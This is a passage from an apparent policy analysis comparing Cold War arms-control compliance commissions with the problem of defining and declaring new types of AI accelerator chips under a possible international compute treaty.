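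The SALT commission only had to "consider" compliance questions, while the commissions under the later treaties had to "resolve" them. The stronger wording made little difference, because a single party could still block a decision by objecting.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) gave each government a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva. Under the commission's regulations, the two commissioners took turns presiding and could write to each other between sessions. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct". His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared a violation. But Graybeal did not think the rule on publication gave the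 Soviet commissioner a veto over what the American government could reveal.

START's commission spent much of its time on practical details. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* includes a 1993 statement on how inspectors could tell a training model from a real missile. A training model of the MX had to have a hole at least 25 millimetres wide, drilled through the first-stage casing into the inert propellant. Another statement set midnight Greenwich Mean Time as the starting point for any right that took effect a certain number of days after an event. Because there were five parties, even agreements on these details needed a procedure for governments that consented without signing.

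### Quiet settlements in the 1970s

The United States raised eight compliance questions in the SALT commission between 1973 and 1979. The first concerned new silos of an unfamiliar design that American intelligence had found at Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they violated the 1972 freeze on launchers. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres. The United States gradually accepted this as it gathered more intelligence, and closed the matter in early 1977.

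Another question concerned a radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The radar appeared to have tracked ballistic missiles during tests in 1973 and 1974, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviet Union denied having tested the radar for that purpose and said the treaty allowed the use of such radars for range safety and measurement. The activity stopped shortly afterwards.

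The clearest violation was the easiest to settle. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make room for new submarine missiles, but it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States could raise it. The two sides agreed that the Soviet Union would finish by 1 June and that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin sea trials until then. The Soviet Union met both conditions.

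The main Soviet complaint was about shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction. Until 1972, the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, the United States used shelters of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at a time. It said they only kept out the weather, while the Soviet Union said they hid the silos from its satellites. In 1977, the United States cut their size by almost half without admitting any wrongdoing. The Soviet Union still objected, and the United States later offered to stop using them.

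Privacy helped in these cases because it let a government change its behaviour without admitting a violation. The Soviet Union did this when it removed a net from a test silo while maintaining that the agreement did not forbid it.

The commission did not resolve every question from this period. It put off the argument over the SS-19's size, for example, because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition of a heavy missile. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article by a former employee of the American arms control agency, therefore overstates the commission's record when it says that all the questions were satisfactorily resolved.

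### The early 1980s

The commission suspended its work on procedures for SALT II in spring 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Senate's failure to approve the treaty. In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis critical of the Reagan administration, Everard writes that the new administration postponed the March 1981 session until 27 May. The administration had not decided whether to keep observing the SALT agreements or even whether to keep using the commission.

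In September 1982, the United States accused the Soviet Union of secretly deploying the SS-16, which SALT II banned. The Soviet delegation replied that it was neither deploying nor producing the missile, and that no clause of SALT II applied to it anyway. The two sides could not agree and adjourned until December.

The American and Soviet governments blamed each other for the lack of progress. In a message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan said the Soviet Union had been unwilling to meet the basic concerns the United States had raised in the commission. Defense Secretary Weinberger went further in 1985, calling the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept", according to the Los Angeles Times piece.

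A British minister told Parliament that Moscow had answered Reagan's report with its own list of alleged American violations, including of SALT II (Hansard, 1984). A year later, Moscow formally protested the American charges and accused Washington of trying to "poison the atmosphere" before new arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985).

Some Americans also blamed Washington. In *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, Pringle argued in 1983 that the administration was abandoning a decade of successful private settlements by making its charges public. The former arms control official alleged that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to use the meetings only to make accusations and forbidden him to explore questionable practices with the Soviets. If true, this would explain much of the deadlock. But the White House described its exchanges in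 the commission as "extensive", and the official was writing to defend SALT II against the administration.

The dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, supports the American account. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but the Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists thought negotiation could resolve the matter and reported that Moscow had made offers to resolve it. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar was meant to track objects in space, then admitted in October 1989 that it violated the treaty. The facts had been visible from space since 1983, but no one could make Moscow admit the obvious violation until Soviet policy changed. In this case, at least, the commission's failure was not due to American unwillingness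 to listen.

### One warhead under a cover

In the 1980s, the dispute over the SS-25 was about whether it was a new type of missile. Under START, its type was settled, but inspectors had trouble confirming that each missile carried only one warhead, and the treaty's commission had to deal with that problem.

Inspectors had 15 minutes to examine the front section of a missile. The inspected country could cover the reentry vehicles to protect design secrets, and the State Department complained in 2005 that Russian covers had sometimes made it hard to tell how many reentry vehicles were underneath. Removing the covers would have shown the number, but also design details that Russia was entitled to hide.

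Russia therefore demonstrated its cover to American inspectors at the Vypolzovo missile base in February 2006. They measured it, and both sides signed a report. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes how later inspections would use that report:

1. Before the inspection, Russian escorts threaded a wire cable through every part of the cover's rear frame so that nobody could take it apart unnoticed. The inspectors sealed the ends of the cable.
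2. The inspectors measured the cover's length, the outside diameters of its front and rear frames, and the narrowest opening in the rear frame. They took each measurement twice and averaged the results.
3. The escorts tied a cord to the rear frame, and the inspectors sealed its ends. Once the cover was on the missile, the ends hung outside it, so the inspectors could see that the frame was the one they had measured.
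4. After the 15 minutes, the escorts removed the cover and the inspectors checked all the seals.

The opening in the rear frame had measured 87 centimetres in 2006. This was presumably the most useful figure, because the frame fitted around the reentry vehicle and a narrow opening left little room for a second vehicle. Each average had to be within five percent of the 2006 figure, so the average for the opening could be anything from 82.7 to 91.3 centimetres. If the inspectors measured 90 centimetres and then 92, the average of 91 would pass, at 4.6 percent above the 2006 figure, although the second measurement alone would have failed.

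If all four averages passed and the seals were intact, the inspectors recorded that they had "indirectly confirmed" the missile's warhead limit. The wording was accurate, because they had not seen the warhead but had shown that the cover was like the one in the demonstration and that Russia had fitted it in the same way. A five percent margin was ample, since an opening four centimetres wider would hardly make room for another warhead.

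The arrangement also included a trial period. It took full effect 30 days after the first inspection that used it, unless the United States reported by then that its inspectors could not confirm the limit and had not resolved the problem on the spot. This gave Russia a good reason to help the inspectors confirm the limit on that first inspection.

### The RS-24

On 29 May 2007, six days after the date of that arrangement, Russia first flight-tested the RS-24, a truck-mounted missile with several warheads. It looked much like the Topol-M, which Russia had declared as a variant of the SS-25, but Russia presented the RS-24 as a new missile.

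In the 1980s, Moscow insisted that the SS-25 was an old missile, because SALT II did not allow it another new one. START gave Moscow a reason to call a missile new instead, because a further variant of the SS-25 would have been limited to one warhead.

A hypothetical force of 50 missiles with four warheads each shows the advantage of classifying a missile as a new type. The missiles would be illegal as a variant, but as a new type they would count as 200 warheads towards START's limit of 6,000. Russia had fewer than 4,000 warheads on START's count by 2009, so an extra 200 would have left it well below the limit.

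Whether the RS-24 really met START's definition is hard to tell from public figures, and the answer could depend on the baseline. Suppose it had the same first stage as the Topol-M and a throw-weight of 1,300 kilograms:

| Baseline | Change in first-stage length | Change in throw-weight | New type under the throw-weight test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-25, original figures | −7% | +30% | Yes |
| Topol-M | None | +8% | No |

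The first-stage lengths here are those of the cylinders START's inspectors used. The test required changes of at least 5 percent in length and 21 percent in throw-weight. Russia would have preferred the first comparison, while an American critic who thought the RS-24 was just a Topol-M with more warheads would have preferred the second.

Some critics in Washington called the tests a violation, but the US government did not publicly make that finding. Russia waited to deploy the RS-24 until after START expired in December 2009. New START then removed the reason for the dispute without deciding whether the tests had violated START. It listed the RS-24 as a separate type and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, so the missile's classification no longer determined how many it could carry.

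### Weapons that fitted no category

The rules on new types applied to ballistic missiles and bombers. START and New START also recognised that a party might invent a weapon that was neither, which they called a new kind of strategic offensive arm.

Under START, either party could ask the commission whether a weapon was of a new kind, even if its owner had not declared it one. The Federation of American Scientists edition of the American commentary mentions rocket-launched gliders as a possible example. The parties could settle easy cases in advance. In January 1991, the United States told Soviet negotiators that Pegasus, a three-stage rocket for launching satellites, was not a weapon and so fell outside the treaty, and the Soviet side accepted this.

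Under New START, a party could still raise the question of whether a weapon was a new kind. But the treaty set no measurable criteria for a new kind, and it did not require the owner to delay deployment while the commission discussed the weapon. In 2010, this suited the United States, which was considering fast non-nuclear weapons and did not want Russia to be able to block them. Russia took the opposite view in its law approving the treaty, which held that the commission should settle such questions before deployment.

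The two governments' interests had reversed by March 2018, when President Putin announced several new nuclear weapons, including Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. New START defined an ICBM by its ballistic flight path, so neither weapon was one, and neither was a submarine-launched ballistic missile or a heavy bomber.

American officials wanted limits on two new Russian weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon. Russia said that covering them would require amending the treaty, not just a discussion in the commission. It accepted that the treaty covered two of its other new systems, the heavy Sarmat missile and the Avangard glider, which flew on an existing type of ICBM.

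Russia had the stronger argument based on the treaty's text. The limits applied to three listed categories, and the right to raise a question about a new kind of weapon did not add a fourth. But the American concern was reasonable, since a limit on warheads loses some of its value if a country can put additional ones on a torpedo.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some American experts wanted to refuse to extend New START unless Russia agreed to count the new weapons. Others wanted to extend it first and negotiate about the new weapons later, because most of them would not enter service until the late 2020s. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without an agreement on the new weapons. In October 2025, Putin announced successful tests of both Burevestnik and Poseidon.

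### How New START ended

The treaty's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. It then postponed a session of the commission due to open in Cairo that November. In January 2023, the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

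Russia also had a complaint that the commission had not settled. The United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. Since 2018, Russia had said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible.

On 21 February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He blamed Western support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then responded by withholding its own data and most notices.

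Without inspections or data exchanges, compliance became harder to judge. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It is very hard to confirm such a small excess from satellite photographs.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement. The parties had already used the one five-year extension the treaty permitted, which ended on 5 February 2026. That day, Trump said he wanted American experts to work on a new and modernised treaty instead of extending the old one. Later that month, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

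That resembles the informal promise of mutual restraint that kept SALT II going until 1986, but now neither side has a commission where it can question the other's figures.

### Why were some disputes easier to settle?

Disputes were easier to settle when the parties had agreed on a baseline, could answer the question by measurement, and had a reason to want the answer.

| Dispute | Agreed baseline | Measurable question | Both sides wanted to settle | Outcome |
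|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of launchers | Procedures of 1974 | Yes | Yes | Settled in 1976 |
| Minuteman shelters | None | Partly | Yes | American concessions |
| SS-25 as a new type | None until START | Yes, with better data | No | Overtaken by START |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Location rule of 1972 | Yes | Not until the late 1980s | Soviet admission in 1989 |
| SS-25's single warhead | Demonstration report of 2006 | Yes | Yes | Arrangement of 2007 |
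| RS-24 | Open to dispute | Yes | Unclear | Overtaken by New START |
| New kinds of arms | None | No | No | Unsettled |

Political interest seems to have mattered most. An agreed rule covered the Krasnoyarsk radar and its location was obvious, yet the Soviet Union held out for six years. There was no agreed size limit for the Minuteman shelters, but the United States made them smaller because doing so cost little and it wanted the SALT talks to continue.

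The two governments worked out the SS-25 procedure in 2007 even though their relations were already deteriorating. Both still valued START's inspections, and the procedure kept Russia's warhead design secret while giving the United States evidence that its inspectors could record. By 2023, Russia no longer thought inspections were worth the access they gave the United States, and a better measuring procedure would not have changed its mind.

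## What would count as a new type of AI accelerator?

A compute treaty would have to define which chips it covers and which of those count as new types. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a treaty would separate AI chips from other chips much as American export controls do. No law defines when an AI chip is a new type. But the export controls contain formulas for measuring chips, and Nvidia's response to them shows how a chipmaker designs around a threshold.

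### How American export controls measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it is multiplying. If the chip has several processing units, their results are added together. Nvidia's H100 gets the same figure at two precisions:

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

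TPP thus removes the factor of two between the precisions. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The H100 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

The definitions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which also covers several awkward cases. If a chip has different TPPs at different precisions, the highest one counts. Multiplying a 16-bit number by a 4-bit number counts as a 16-bit operation. Many chips can skip zeros to run up to twice as fast on suitable data. Makers often advertise this higher rate, but TPP is calculated from the rate without skipping. Otherwise, the bureau uses the highest rate that makers claim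 in their own literature.

A chip for data centres falls under the controls if it meets any of these conditions:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Other chips, such as those for gaming, are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added licence requirements for several countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. Its summary lists no change to the thresholds above.

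### Chips designed around the thresholds

The US government has had to change its performance measures before. In 2006, it replaced an older formula for computer performance with one that a group of exporting countries had agreed on, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Its first measure for AI chips lasted only a year.

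The October 2022 controls applied to chips that had both a performance figure of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a performance figure of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. Nvidia left the chip's computing performance unchanged, cut its link speed to 400 and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 to make the H800. Even including the 128 gigabytes per second of its ordinary connection to the server, the H800's total was 528, below the 600 threshold.

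In October 2023, the United States replaced these conditions with simpler ones based on TPP and performance density (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). Link speed no longer mattered, so the H800, with a TPP of 15,832, was far over the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had the H100's full link speed but only 15 percent of its arithmetic performance. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have brought it under control at that TPP.

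The H20 passed partly because its die is so large relative to its performance. If Nvidia had built a chip with the same TPP on a die of 400 square millimetres, its performance density would have been 5.92, which would have put it in the stricter group. The density rule exists because a buyer can link several small, efficient chips to replace one big one. But it also gives makers a reason to sell big dies that run far below their potential.

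Nvidia also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and 19 percent more memory bandwidth, so the H20 could generate text for a single user faster than the H100, even though it was meant to be a weaker substitute. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for arithmetic, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

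In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia mentioned memory and link bandwidth in its account of the order. Under the next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *BIS Reverses Course*, a page by the data-centre services firm Introl, puts AMD's MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second. The bureau names the MI325X as an example, so it probably set the limits with that chip in mind, much as the SALT II negotiators set the limit for heavy missiles at the SS-19.

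The January rule also made it hard to design another chip just for China. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. For each chip, a maker may export at most half as much total computing power as it has shipped to American customers, so the rule allows no exports of a chip without American customers.

### An illustrative test

The test below is an illustration, not a published proposal. As under START, one sufficient difference makes a chip a new type, and each new chip must be compared with the original values of every type its maker has declared.

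| Feature | What makes the chip a new type |
|---|---|
| Compute dies in the package | A different number |
| Manufacturing process | A different process generation |
| Memory type | A different generation |
| Number formats | A new format that the multiplying circuits handle directly |
| Peak arithmetic, at each precision both chips support | A difference above the margin |
| Memory capacity | A difference above the margin |
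| Memory bandwidth | A difference above the margin |
| Link bandwidth | A difference above the margin |

The margin could be 5 percent, as in SALT II, or 20 percent, which is close to START's threshold for throw-weight.

Each feature needs a definition as careful as START's rule that the length of a solid-fuel stage excludes the nozzle. The January 2026 rule already defines bandwidth well. Memory bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the package. Link bandwidth is the total in both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to other chips in the same package, and no connection counts toward both measures. By this definition, the H100's link bandwidth is 1,028 gigabytes per second, rather than the 900 that Nvidia usually quotes, which excludes the connection to the server.

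Even counting chips requires a definition. In March 2025, Nvidia called its planned Rubin rack the NVL144, after the 144 compute dies in it. By January 2026, Nvidia had renamed it the NVL72, after the 72 packages that hold those dies. If a treaty limited "chips" without defining the word, counts of the same hardware could differ by a factor of two.

The process feature can also miss a change of factory. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although most observers thought that the Chinese firm SMIC made the chip. Both factories' processes belong to the 7-nanometre generation, so the test would treat the two versions as one type, whereas a test based on which factory made the die would treat them as two.

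### Nvidia's and Huawei's recent chips

The next table applies the test to two series of chips. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, its Blackwell generation includes the B200, and its Rubin generation follows Blackwell. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Under the test, HBM3 and its improved version, HBM3E, count as one generation.

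| Change | Yes-or-no features | Highest TPP | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | No change | 15,832 to 15,832 (0%) | 80 to 141 (+76%) | 3.35 to 4.8 (+43%) | 900 to 900 (0%) |
| H200 to B200 | Two dies instead of one; 4-bit and 6-bit formats | 15,832 to 36,000 (+127%) | 141 to 180 (+28%) | 4.8 to 8 (+67%) | 900 to 1,800 (+100%) |
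| B200 to Rubin | New process; HBM4 | 36,000 to 140,000 (+289%) | 180 to 288 (+60%) | 8 to 22 (+175%) | 1,800 to 3,600 (+100%) |
| Ascend 910B to 910C | Two dies instead of one (reported) | About 6,000 to 12,800 (+113%) | 64 to 128 (+100%) | 1.6 to 3.2 (+100%) | 392 to 784 (+100%) |
| Ascend 910C to 950PR | 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats; Huawei's own memory | 12,800 to 8,000 (−38%) | 128 to 128 (0%) | 3.2 to 1.6 (−50%) | 784 to 2,000 (+155%) |
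| Ascend 950PR to 950DT | A second type of Huawei memory | 8,000 to 8,000 (0%) | 128 to 144 (+13%) | 1.6 to 4 (+150%) | 2,000 to 2,000 (0%) |

The underlying figures are the makers' claims about peak performance, except for the 910B, where they combine server specifications with outside estimates. The Rubin figures are those Nvidia gave in January 2026. The 950 figures come from a roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, before it released either version, so they describe what it planned to build. The link figures are the headline ones and exclude connections to the server.

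Every row is a new type on its measured features alone, even with a 20 percent margin. Arithmetic performance alone would not distinguish Huawei's 950PR from its 950DT, as with the H100 and H200. Huawei said the 950PR and 950DT use the same die and differ in their memory.

The figures in the Rubin row depend heavily on numerical precision. Nvidia rated the chip at 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 78 percent more than the B200, and at 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, 289 percent more. At 4 bits it claimed 35,000 trillion in training and 50,000 trillion in inference, which give TPPs of 140,000 and 200,000. Nvidia attributed the difference to circuits that compress data as the chip works. The export rule counts only the rate a chip reaches without skipping zeros, but it was not written with this kind of compression in mind, so the two sides of a treaty could easily disagree about which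 figure to count.

This matters because several proposals measure computing power in multiples of one chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. If equivalence is based on TPP, an owner could keep 16 H200s, seven B200s or one Rubin. If it is based on 16-bit arithmetic, the owner could keep three Rubins. Neither method counts the H200's extra memory.

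The 950PR is newer than the 910C but has a lower TPP. Any treaty that rated chips by TPP would give it a lower rating, so Huawei would want it to count as a new type. If it counted as a 910C, each one would use 12,800 of China's allowance instead of 8,000. Russia had a similar interest in calling the RS-24 a new missile. A maker whose new chip was faster than the old type would want it to count as the old type, because the old type's rating would be lower.

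### What 5 percent and 20 percent would catch

The choice of margin makes no difference to the big releases. It matters for the many versions of a chip that a maker sells under one name, or nearly one name:

| Comparison | Largest difference | 5% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB, server module to plug-in card | Memory bandwidth −5.1% | New type | Variant |
| RTX 4090 gaming card to RTX 4090 D | Arithmetic −11% | New type | Variant |
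| H200, server module to plug-in card | Arithmetic −16% | New type | Variant |
| H100, server module to plug-in card | Memory bandwidth −40% | New type | New type |
| H100 to H800 | Link bandwidth −56% | New type | New type |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China after the 2023 rule. The original card had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia cut its arithmetic throughput by 11 percent, which lowered the TPP to about 4,700, just under the threshold of 4,800.

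A 5 percent margin would create many types that hardly matter. The two A100s in the first row have the same peak arithmetic speed, and a treaty would gain little from treating them separately. But a 20 percent margin would allow real improvements to go undeclared. A state could replace 100,000 chips with a version 19 percent faster, giving it the equivalent of 119,000 of the old chips, without having to declare a new type.

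The 20 percent margin looks better if the treaty also has START's category of declared variants, because a change of, say, 10 percent would then require a short notice and an updated rating. Without that category, a 5 percent margin would be safer, despite the extra paperwork.

### Hard cases

Chipmakers usually sell large dies with some parts disabled. The H100's die has 144 blocks of computing circuits, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the server module and 114 in the plug-in card, partly so that it can sell dies with small defects. A version with all 144 enabled would be 9 percent faster than the server module at the same clock speed. It would count as a new type if the rule required a 5 percent difference in speed, but as a variant if the rule required 20 percent.

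A sensible rule would measure the chip as sold if the maker has permanently disabled the units, for example by burning out fuses on the die. If anyone can turn the units back on, the rule would count them as working. The treaty could also borrow SALT II's exception for lighter payloads and let a cut-down chip stay in its parent type if the owner accepts the parent's full rating. Makers would then not have to declare each version separately, though few would accept the full rating for a chip as weak as the H20.

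**A firmware update.** Some limits exist only in software. In 2021, Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that was supposed to halve its speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weeks later, the company published a test version of its driver that removed the limit by mistake.

If an update like that made an accelerator 25 percent faster, 100,000 chips already in service would become equivalent to 125,000 without anyone making more. The test should therefore apply to a chip's current performance, and a big enough update should make every chip that can receive it a new type. START did something similar when it raised the throw-weight of every deployed missile of a type after one test flight. The January 2026 export rule already requires applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

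**A new number format.** Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic, which does twice as many operations per second as its 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation uses half as many bits, so TPP, the official measure, is 36,000 either way. If a developer can get equally good results from 4-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast in practice, but its TPP is the same. The yes-or-no question about formats is meant to catch such changes.

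The test should cover only number formats that the multiplying circuits handle directly. Software can store a model's weights as 4-bit numbers on almost any chip and convert them to 16 bits before multiplying. This saves memory but doesn't make the arithmetic faster, and a test that counted it would reclassify old chips as new types whenever someone wrote software to support another format.

**The same chips in a bigger system.** Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in servers of eight and in racks of 72, all linked at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips to make up for each chip being slower than Nvidia's. A larger system can handle models that a smaller one cannot, but it would not count as new under the test, because each chip has the same memory, arithmetic speed and link speed as before.

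Stretching the definition of a chip to cover this would be a mistake, because the November 2026 rule sets a separate limit for whole facilities. A licence is needed if a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this applies to sites networked to operate as a single pool.

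The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, or about 333 B200s. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would stay below it and five would exceed it. But the total is the same whether the links between the chips are fast or slow. To account for link speed, a treaty would need a separate type for systems, defined by how many accelerators can work together at full link speed.

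### Would nearly every release be new?

One objection to a test like this is that almost every accelerator would count as new. Between late 2020 and 2026, Nvidia introduced the 80-gigabyte A100, the A800, H100, H800, H20, H200, B200 and Rubin. Each differs from all the earlier ones by more than 20 percent in at least one measured feature. Nvidia would therefore have introduced eight new types in about six years, and this list omits several other products.

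If newness triggered a ban, the objection would be decisive. A treaty that allowed one new type, as SALT II did, would have stopped Nvidia at the 80-gigabyte A100, and no American government would have signed it. Designers would also have had a strong reason to aim for changes of 4.9 or 19.9 percent. Nvidia got the H20 to within 1.3 percent of a threshold to gain access to one country's market, and it would presumably try at least as hard to be allowed to release a chip at all.

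The objection is much weaker if a new type only has to be declared and given its own rating, which is closer to what START required. Eight declarations in six years are not a heavy burden for a company that already publishes a detailed data sheet for each chip. If variants had to be declared too, a maker would gain little by staying just inside the margin.

A treaty needs the test to take the decision about what counts as a new type away from the maker. Requiring a declaration for every model would leave that decision with the maker, who decides what a model is, as the two versions of the A100 show.

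The definition above could probably be simpler, though. In the table's six comparisons, every chip already counts as new on its measured features, so the number of dies, the process and the memory type add nothing. They could also cause false alarms, for instance if a maker split one large die into two smaller ones to reduce defects and got the same performance. Number formats are worth keeping, since a new format can make a chip much more useful without changing any of the other figures.

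Besides requiring paperwork, disclosure would reveal specifications that are valuable to competitors before a chip's launch. In a treaty between the United States and China, the government receiving them would have national champions of its own. A maker might therefore still design a chip to stay inside the margin if that let it keep the details secret for longer.

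## What would a state have to declare about a new accelerator, and when?

A test for new types is useful only if someone has to report the measurements. Published proposals for governing AI chips would require a lot of reporting, but mostly about how many chips already exist, where they are and who owns them. START required the same kind of reporting for missiles, but it also required notice of a new missile before its first flight.

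### What the proposals cover

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to stop the development of superintelligence. Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each state would have to place every group of chips above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. It would also submit a register of these chips, with their location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. That is about twice as often as START's six-monthly data exchange.

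The draft is also stricter than START about movement. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. START's notification protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed a party to move an undeployed missile first and report it within 48 hours of arrival. The draft's commentary cites START, including its classified agreement on exchanging site diagrams, as a precedent for declaring assets.

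The register would need to record each type's memory as well as its speed, because the draft also limits the combined memory of an unmonitored group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit cuts the number of H200s an owner could keep unmonitored from 16 to nine.

New chips would come under monitoring as soon as a factory began making them. The draft's articles on chips don't require a separate notice for a new design, probably because another article restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify such work as prohibited or controlled, and states would have to open controlled work to review. A better accelerator would therefore face scrutiny while still research, long before it could be registered. A cut-down chip such as the H20 might fall outside the restriction but would still have to be registered.

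Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible, and think governments could set one up in under a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. For chips still in development, they suggest that international inspectors might evaluate designs and test randomly chosen samples. These inspections would check for the agreed security features rather than measure a chip's speed, but inspectors with that much access could learn nearly everything a new-type declaration would contain.

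*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries would export the best AI chips only to states that met agreed safeguards. The agreement would start with a registry that tracked each "state-of-the-art" chip from fabrication to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

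A new chip would enter this registry when a factory made it, if someone had judged it state of the art. Belfield's outline leaves open who would decide. It also builds on American export controls, and Huawei is not among the six companies. The registry would help the United States and its allies keep track of their own chips, but they would not learn from it what Huawei was about to release, nor would China learn about Nvidia's upcoming chips.

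More recent work examines how to check chips after their release. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be ready in about a year for confirming where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies verification and enforcement mechanisms, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls built into hardware as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Inspectors using any of these methods would still need a reliable record of what each type of chip can do.

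### When should the duty begin?

When a company finishes designing a new accelerator, it sends the design to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks for printing the circuits on silicon wafers, and the first samples come back some months later. Engineers test them, fix mistakes and send some to big customers, and then volume production begins. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its Rubin chips had taped out, and in January 2026 that they were in full production.

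Any of these stages could trigger a duty to declare:

| Stage | Nearest START event | What a notice would reveal | Who else could observe it | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design goes to the factory | None | Expected performance, factory, process | The factory | Easily, by using a front company |
| First samples | First prototype leaves the factory | Better performance estimates, likely release date | The factory, packaging firm and early customers | Fairly easily, by calling early production "samples" |
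| Volume production | Twentieth flight test | Final performance, output | The factory and its memory and packaging suppliers | With more difficulty, by splitting orders or storing unpackaged dies |
| First installation | First deployment | Location, customer | Data-centre staff and inspectors | By storing finished chips or using a secret site |
| Later revision | New variant | Changed performance | Customers who test the chip | Easily, by keeping the old name |

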